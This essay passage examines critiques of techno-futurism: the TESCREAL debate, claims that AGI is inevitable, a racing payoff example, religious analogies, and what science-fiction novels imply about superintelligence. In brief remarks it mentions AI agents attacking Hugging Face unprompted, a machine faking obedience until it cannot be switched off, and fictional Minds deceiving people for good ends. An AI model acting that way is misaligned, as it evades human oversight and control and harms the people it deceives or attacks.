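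Cave also suggests that some people fear superintelligence because they grew up believing that superior minds naturally rule, and so expect a superior machine to rule them. He notes that many of those who worry most are affluent white men, the group that this belief has long favoured. He offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and even if it is correct, it does not weaken the arguments about what a machine might do to reach its goals.

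### The quarrel over TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres direct a similar criticism at today's AI industry. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, which hopes for many new kinds of posthuman mind
- singularitarianism, which expects superintelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which wants those minds to spread through the universe
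- rationalism, here meaning a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper's thesis. It says that much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people across a wide range of tasks, comes from Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also says that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use talk of safety to avoid accountability.

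Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the label groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, yet both count as TESCREAL. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The article appeared in 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, so it comes from one of the accused groups.

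Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders might miss, for example that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But the two men disagree about whether more intelligence will turn out well by default, and a criticism that applies equally to both can't settle that question.

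Descent from eugenics doesn't make a view false either. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and later researchers have used it to show where he was wrong. But an idea's origins can be a reason to examine it closely. If the people who decide what counts as a good outcome have inherited a low opinion of some lives, the outcome they choose may leave those lives out. That would defeat the assumption that the outcome will be good for everyone. To show that this is happening, Gebru and Torres need evidence about what today's AI developers believe and build, which the views of people in the 1920s can't provide.

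Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. They say that nobody can test AGI properly because it is supposed to do almost anything, whereas engineers can test a bridge or a medicine because they know what it is for. They would prefer systems with limited, well-defined purposes. Developers do test general systems on samples of tasks, much as examiners test doctors, but a sample may miss a rare and serious failure.

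### Who gains from inevitability

In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that San Francisco's hippies and free-market businessmen had come to share a belief that computer networks would inevitably free individuals from governments and big companies. This view left out the public money that had paid for the early internet. Andreessen himself helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, at a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois.

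It also left out the people who would not be free. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) recounts how Barbrook and Cameron compared this future with the democracy Jefferson wanted, which relied on slaves. Robots would now do the slaves' work. Boucher and McAvan see TESCREAL as the latest version of the same ideology.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the heads of AI companies benefit from making superintelligence seem inevitable, even when they warn that it could kill everyone. If people believe it is coming anyway, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only who should, and each company can say that its rivals would be less careful. Investors also forgive losses that they would not accept from a business with ordinary ambitions. O'Sullivan says people neglect the harm that AI already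 does to workers, such as warehouse staff whose handheld devices time their movements and moderators who look at images of abuse to train software to recognise such images.

The essay appeared in December 2025, and later events have weakened parts of it. O'Sullivan wrote that the companies' story called for minimal regulation, but by late 2026 Amodei was asking for laws. A swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which also made it harder to treat dangerous AI as hypothetical.

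In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments studied the public, though, and O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about governments and funders.

His most persuasive point is that people don't need technical knowledge to take part in the decision. They can decide whether the police should use AI models to predict crime without knowing how the models learn, just as they can debate transport policy without knowing how an engine works.

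In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the basis for the certainty that AGI will transform society, leaving aside whether AGI would be good or bad. Much of the support for this belief comes from extrapolating past trends. The historian Henry Adams did the same more than a century ago. He started from the rate at which coal output doubled and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

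Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts by extending curves. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off, estimated in 2005 that internet use in the United States would settle at about 72% of the population, but it is now around 92%. Bostrom distrusted such curves and relied on surveys of experts. But Fisher and Severini point out that about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys, so these respondents were probably more likely than most to take AGI seriously.

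They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two companies each decide whether to race, and one of them faces these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 5 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will race, its expected payoff is 4 from holding back and 3.6 from racing, so it holds back. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its expected payoff is 2.5 from holding back and 3 from racing, so it races. It does better by racing once it thinks the chance is above one in three. If the rival has the same payoffs, a rumour that everyone is racing could start a race that neither company wanted.

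Some races work differently. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, the company would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Stopping the race would then require an enforceable agreement, like the fine on the fish farmers who switch off their filters.

Inevitability supports the step from the claim that more intelligence brings more good to the conclusion that nobody needs to steer, because steering something that nobody can influence would be pointless. It has no bearing on whether more intelligence does bring more good. The selection argument and Sutton's four steps both rely on inevitability, but if Fisher and Severini are right, its support for the conclusion that nobody needs to steer is weak.

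People who stand to gain from the claim may be right, but their word is weaker evidence for it than the word of someone with no stake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will turn out fine, and an AI investor assures her that it will. If she thinks he would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, his assurance should raise her estimate only to about 53%. If she heard it instead from a person with no stake, who would say so 90% of the time if it were true and only 20% of the time if it were false, her estimate should rise to about 82%.

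An investor's interests justify giving his word less weight, but not his arguments, which readers can check for themselves. The same applies to people who warn about AI. Fisher and Severini note that Andreessen calls some of them "self-interested opportunists". Interests can also distort the evidence, because AI companies know more about their models than anyone else does and choose much of what to publish.

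### Salvation by machine

The British philosopher Mary Midgley noticed that sober physics books sometimes ended in prophecy. In *Science as Salvation* (1992), she discussed writers such as John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who imagined intelligent life spreading until it controlled all the matter in the universe. She objected when scientists presented such a vision as a finding of science, because readers would then not question it as they would a religion. She accepted that scientists could have faith, since she thought everyone needs some picture of what life is for. But she thought this picture was a poor one, because it prized intellect and neglected bodies, affection and the rest of nature.

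In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced such hopes to the Middle Ages. He argued that some medieval monks began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost, and that the hope of transcendence later passed to people who built rockets and AI. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* similarly describes the technology industry's vision of the future as an ideology of salvation that promises escape from every limit, including death.

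Kurzweil invites the comparison with religion. According to Fisher and Severini, he calls the singularity our "destiny" and traces the growth of order in the universe back to the Big Bang. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, mocks the wider excitement about AGI with the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" and says that so much of it makes him suspicious.

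Critics say the same about people who fear AI. O'Sullivan compares Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theologians, whose work was brilliant and intricate but had little contact with reality, though he accepts that the circle helped to clarify questions of control. An anonymous member of the circle once suggested something close to a doctrine of hell, that a future superintelligence might punish people who had not helped to create it.

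Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. Brennan is in favour of religion if working with others towards a better world counts as religion.

A belief can look religious and still be true. During the Cold War, people who feared nuclear war sounded like preachers of Armageddon, but the warheads were real. If resembling a religion were enough to refute a belief, we would have to reject both the hope of a machine paradise and the fear of a machine apocalypse, and expect something in between without looking at any evidence about machines.

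Kurzweil's dated predictions can fail, and some have, which could give believers a reason to change their minds. No outcome could count against Verdon's "will of the universe", because whatever happens is part of it.

The comparison is strongest on the words "by default". Believers in providence trust that events will work out for the best because someone good is in charge. Those who make the techno-futurist claim have the same trust, but they have to place it in intelligence, markets or physics instead of God, and none of these is known to care about people. If the criticism is sound, it therefore defeats the premise that intelligence automatically brings good results. Someone who gives evidence for that premise has answered the criticism, even if they sound religious.

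### Half of all children

The strongest general reply to these critics is that technical progress has already done so much for people. Brennan says that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of 15, and that 96% do now. If each child's chances are independent, a couple with six children once had a less than 2% chance of seeing them all reach that age. Today the chance would be about 78%. Extreme poverty has also become much rarer, and Brennan says economic growth is the only effective cure anyone has found.

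Brennan uses these facts against Torres, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. The question is fair, although Brennan acknowledges that Torres may mean only unusually dangerous technologies.

This reply has less force against the other critics. Weber thought science couldn't choose people's aims, but he didn't think people should give it up. O'Sullivan praises small, locally run AI projects in medicine and farming. But Horkheimer can't easily dismiss the record, because people used instrumental reason to save those children, and hardly anyone doubts that saving them was good.

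The eradication of smallpox depended on an aim that nearly everyone already shared, and on people organising to reach it. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in 1977. Better needles and a vaccine that survived the heat helped to end it, as did the decision of the world's governments, including both sides in the Cold War, to eradicate it everywhere.

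Where people's aims conflict, the record is more mixed. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air. Fertiliser made this way now helps feed a large part of humanity. In April 1915 Haber used his skill as a chemist again when he directed the first large attack with chlorine gas, at Ypres in Belgium.

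## What science fiction has said about maximised intelligence

Technologists who want to picture great intelligence put to good use often turn to novels. They most often cite the Culture, an interstellar society in a series of books by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks that began in 1987. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats, and its thirty trillion people have everything they need without having to work.

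Boucher and McAvan collected technology leaders' praise for Iain Banks's Culture novels. Elon Musk calls himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Amazon founder Jeff Bezos calls Banks a huge personal favourite, and Amazon tried to adapt the novels for television. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, recommended *The Player of Games* to his followers. Demis Hassabis has called the series the best picture of life after AGI, and Amodei cites it in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Billionaires' admiration for the books is surprising because Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich.

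### Life under the Minds

Techno-futurists often leave daily life vague, but Banks describes it in detail in *A few notes on The Culture*. The essay appeared in an internet discussion group in August 1994, according to *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks Culture Novels* (2017). People in the Culture live for 350 to 400 years and usually have one child each. They have no laws, but a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

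Most people in Banks's Culture live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats with about twenty times the Earth's surface area and room for perhaps 50 billion people each. A quarter of an Orbital's surface is land, so each person would have about 5 hectares. Andreessen wants 50 billion people on Earth, where each would have 0.3 hectares of land. Banks admits that there may be no material strong enough to build an Orbital.

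Humans and machines can vote on any decision that affects them. But the ships don't need humans to run them, and Banks gives the humans on board a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when the humans propose a detour to watch a star explode.

Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels make rule by superintelligence look normal and harmless. Life in the Culture is so pleasant that readers may not mind that machines have taken over most of its politics. They also worry about Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which deceives people for good ends. In *The Player of Games*, the Minds send a champion player to a cruel empire that fills its highest offices through a game. His success helps destroy the empire, and he learns only afterwards how thoroughly the Minds have used him. Banks meant readers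 to feel uneasy about this. Boucher and McAvan say that a reader who misses the irony could conclude that superior minds are entitled to manipulate everyone else, and that a wonderful future excuses lost jobs and weaker democracy on the way there.

They don't show that any executive has made a decision because of a novel, and they accept that fiction doesn't strictly determine what the industry does. They also say little about the Culture's votes. Its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight a war, and those opposed broke away. But a vote protects people only if they can act when the winner ignores it, and people who rely on a Mind for their air could do very little. Banks knew the objection. The main character of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people have let their machines rule them.

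### Why the Minds are kind

The Culture supports the techno-futurist claim only if the Minds are kind because they are intelligent. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* notes that the books sometimes suggest this, but that they also contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness even in Banks's universe.

Banks's essay attributes the Minds' character to design. The Culture's AIs design their successors to want to live, to want to experience and understand things, and to enjoy thinking. A few turn out badly, and the Culture offers them a choice of redesign, a more limited role or exile. Both the design and these remedies are forms of steering. Banks doesn't list kindness among the designed traits, and a machine with only those traits might be curious about people the way a biologist is curious about mice. He says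 it is "quite possible" that AIs would help the civilisation that made them, but also that real ones might refuse to have anything to do with their creators.

Banks does rely on intelligence in one passage, where he asks why a machine would fill the universe with copies of itself and answers that any AI would find the idea mad and boring. That is true of the Minds because they enjoy the unknown. A machine that wanted only to copy itself would find the work no more boring than Bostrom's sand-counter would find counting sand. Banks concedes that such machines occasionally appear, probably by accident, and trusts more rounded minds to stop them, but those minds would need to be stronger or have a head start.

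The Minds are also less gentle than some admirers remember. In *Look to Windward*, a Mind that destroys itself is haunted by the people it killed when it blew up inhabited Orbitals during a war. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* mentions this Mind's self-destruction but says that no Mind ever harms a person.

Banks rejected the selection argument. He called the market "a crude and essentially blind system" that can't distinguish unused matter from suffering. He wanted a planned economy in which ordinary citizens set the goals, and he valued intelligence partly because it makes planning possible. Verdon and Andreessen would regard such planning as central control that stops progress.

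### Five stories that each deny a premise

Other writers have imagined great intelligence turning out badly, or doing people no good. Each of these five stories contradicts an assumption that an argument for the claim depends on.

| Story | Premise it denies | Argument that needs the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Watts, *Blindsight* (2006) | A highly intelligent mind will be conscious | Successor |
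| Charles Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | People share in the gains when competition produces smarter minds | Selection |
| Stanisław Lem, *Golem XIV* (1981) | A superintelligence will work on the problems people want solved | Problem-solving |
| E. M. Forster, *The Machine Stops* (1909) | People live better once a machine has solved their problems | Problem-solving |
| Kurt Vonnegut, *Galápagos* (1985) | Evolution favours greater intelligence | Selection |

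In *Blindsight*, a spaceship's crew meets a huge alien object that talks to them in fluent English, which it learned from human broadcasts. The crew's linguist realises that it doesn't understand what it says. The creatures inside solve difficult problems and react faster than people, but they have no awareness. They treat human conversation, with its constant talk about a self, as an attack meant to waste their resources. Faggella would not want to hand the future to such creatures, however intelligent they were.

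Watts gives his scientific reasons in the novel's *Notes and References*. He says that, at least under routine conditions, consciousness does little except approve what the unconscious brain has already done and take the credit. Someone driving a familiar road home may remember nothing of the journey. But someone learning to drive has to concentrate, so evidence about routine tasks doesn't show that an unconscious mind could master new ones. Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* calls the book more disturbing now that billions of people talk to chatbots. Chatbots have made one part of the story easier to believe, because they converse fluently and nobody can tell for certain whether they feel anything.

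*Accelerando* follows a family through several decades in which software takes over the economy. Machines descended from trading systems develop a form of commerce called Economics 2.0, which people can join only by altering their minds so much that they are hardly human. The machines take apart the inner planets to build computers, and ordinary people leave. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) compares the machines to superintelligent corporate raiders that win by being too good at economics.

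This could happen without violence. Suppose a person earns 10 units a year and a machine company will pay 50 a year for the land she lives on. If she rents, her landlord will prefer the company. If she owns the land, she can lease it to the company and be much richer, but she will have to live somewhere else, where the same thing may happen. Comparative advantage, which Andreessen relies on, doesn't guarantee that she can afford a home. Governments could reserve land for people, but they would then be steering the outcome.

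In Lem's *Golem XIV*, the US military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. Golem XIV has no interest in war or American power and prefers philosophy. It lectures to scientists for a while, partly about the flaws evolution left in humans, and then stops speaking. It doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it doesn't use its intelligence to cure diseases either.

Companies would probably switch off a machine that refused to work, as Lem's Golems do, and sell one that obeyed. This selection would fail once a machine was clever enough to fake obedience until nobody could switch it off. Lem's story also counts against the common assumption that a superintelligence must either serve people or attack them.

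The people in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* live underground, each in a small room where a worldwide Machine delivers food, music and conversation at the press of a button. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore calls this a room without a view, after Forster's novel of the previous year, *A Room with a View*. People lecture to one another through screens and dislike going outside. A young man begs his mother to see the world above, but she refuses. The Machine then begins to fail, and nobody can mend it because nobody understands the whole of it any longer. Mother and son die together.

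Forster's Machine isn't superintelligent. A superintelligent one might repair itself, so the collapse is the part of the story that applies least to AI. The lost abilities matter more, because people who can no longer manage without a machine can't refuse what it does. The software firm whose engineers reviewed a shrinking share of their code had taken a small step in this direction. Losing a skill is less serious when many people can still teach it. Few people today can shoe a horse or make a candle, and a defender of the Machine could say they don't regret it, but they could learn if they had to.

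Vonnegut's *Galápagos* blames human misery on brains that are too big. Its narrator, a ghost, looks back from a million years in the future. War and financial panic ruined civilisation in 1986, and a disease then made women infertile everywhere except on one remote island. The descendants of the castaways there evolved fur and flippers. Those with small, streamlined heads swam faster and caught more fish, so brains shrank. People can no longer make weapons or tell complicated lies, and the narrator thinks they are better off.

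Bear (2011), in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade*, groups Vonnegut's *Galápagos* with *Blindsight* as a story about consciousness destroying itself, and considers it a farce. Vonnegut's main complaint is about cleverness, though, and his idea that human brains could shrink has some biological support. Brains use a lot of energy, and selection can shrink them when their benefits don't outweigh that. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about a third the size of ours. Some researchers think its ancestors had much larger brains, though others disagree. If they did, evolution doesn't always favour intelligence. Vonnegut's other conclusion, that people would be happier with less intelligence, is harder to accept, because his future people have no hands and couldn't treat a sick child.

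### Companies without insight

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang criticises Silicon Valley in his essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). He starts with Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wonders how a machine could be so clever and never consider whether this was a good idea. He calls the missing ability "insight", and says that people already live among machines without it, namely corporations. The people who run a company can have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

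He concludes that technologists fear a superintelligence that would stop at nothing because they run their own companies that way. In his view, their fear is probably sincere but doesn't reflect a real threat. He wants governments to regulate companies and companies to behave better.

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang on Slate Star Codex that a resemblance between two things doesn't show that one of them is imaginary. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but that doesn't mean nobody will build one. He added that the worry about AI came first from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, neither of whom ran a technology company. Several readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and didn't need to settle what AI would do. That is a fair defence of most of the essay, but not of its remark about the threat.

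Chiang also writes that a superintelligence ought to realise that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. This is the better-values argument again, and his own comparison with companies counts against it. Alexander points out that the people at Facebook know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A machine might also pursue one goal despite having insight.

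Companies are still a useful test of the techno-futurist claim. A large company can do things no individual could, and whether this helps people depends heavily on the rules it works under. But the reader who described *Accelerando* warns against singling out corporations. Alexander observes that politics rewards whatever wins elections, so a government can also pursue a narrow goal at the expense of what people value.

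Lepore agrees with Chiang that there is no particular reason to expect real robots to be ruthless unless ruthless companies program them to be. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against this, because nobody had asked them to attack anything. In *Ted Chiang*, Perrigo's profile for *Time*, Chiang called a computer that makes itself smarter "a really interesting story idea" but found it jarring that people expected it to happen. The idea is no longer only fiction, because AI companies now say that their models are helping to build the next ones.

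### Warnings that became plans

Charles Stross, who wrote the novel *Accelerando*, thinks that rich technologists have mistaken cautionary tales like his for a road map. His 2023 essay in Scientific American, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, gives the example of Zuckerberg, who spent $10 billion on a virtual world called the Metaverse. The name comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which people escape to the Metaverse from a country that private companies have carved up.

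Stross also blames science fiction itself. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, promoted stories in which inventors got rich and technology solved everything. John W. Campbell, the most influential editor of the following decades, was a racist. According to Stross, later writers copied earlier ones and passed on their assumptions, much as an AI model trained on the output of older models picks up their faults.

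The economist Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that these charges are nearly opposites. The writers are innocent if billionaires have misread their warnings, but billionaires who have absorbed what Gernsback and Campbell wanted to teach have read the stories correctly. Both charges could be true of different books, but neither fits the Culture very well. Banks wasn't writing a warning, and he would have liked to live in the Culture. His admirers in Silicon Valley share his hope for kind machines and plenty, but they overlook his view that people would first have to abandon the market.

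### What a story can prove

Stross says he and his colleagues write to entertain and earn a living, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". It is therefore unwise to build a company on their novels, and *Accelerando* is also poor evidence that AI will drive people from their homes.

Yudkowsky gave the general reasons not to treat fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the world from "statements invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". A forecaster can say something has a 30% chance of happening, but a novelist has to decide whether it happens. The novelist must also supply many details. If a story contains twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right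 is about 12%.

*Accelerando* could be right about its main idea, that machines will price people out of their homes, and wrong about everything else. But the novel doesn't make that idea any more likely to be true, so the argument about prices has to be judged separately.

The large number of stories about murderous machines is not evidence about the risk, because novelists need trouble and would write these stories whether or not real machines were going to be safe. Even Banks set much of the action on the edges of the Culture or outside it. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without a fight, because they would be no fun to watch.

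Stories can also distort a discussion before it starts. Yudkowsky explains this with bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Finding one future among 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 bits, and the first 98 would leave only four candidates, so nearly all of the work goes into finding the few futures that deserve attention. A person who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work. Yudkowsky admits that he made a related mistake. When someone used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

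Fiction is better at showing that something is conceivable than that it is possible. If someone says that a brilliant mind without consciousness makes no sense, *Blindsight* gives them a description of one to check for contradictions. It doesn't show that such a mind could exist, since people can also follow stories about things that may be impossible, such as time travel.

Novels can also help people decide what they want. "Benevolent superintelligence" sounds good to nearly everyone, but readers of Banks disagree about whether they would be content as well-treated passengers. Their reactions to his fictional ships are evidence about human preferences. This evidence is imperfect because a novelist can make a bad society charming, and reading about the Culture for a few hours is different from living in it for four centuries.

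Amodei cites Banks's novel *The Player of Games* to suggest that values like the Culture's tend to win. The hero beats the emperor at the empire's own game, playing in a style that reflects the Culture, but Banks chose that outcome, so it is weak evidence about real societies. The record of wars between democracies and dictatorships, for example, would be better evidence.
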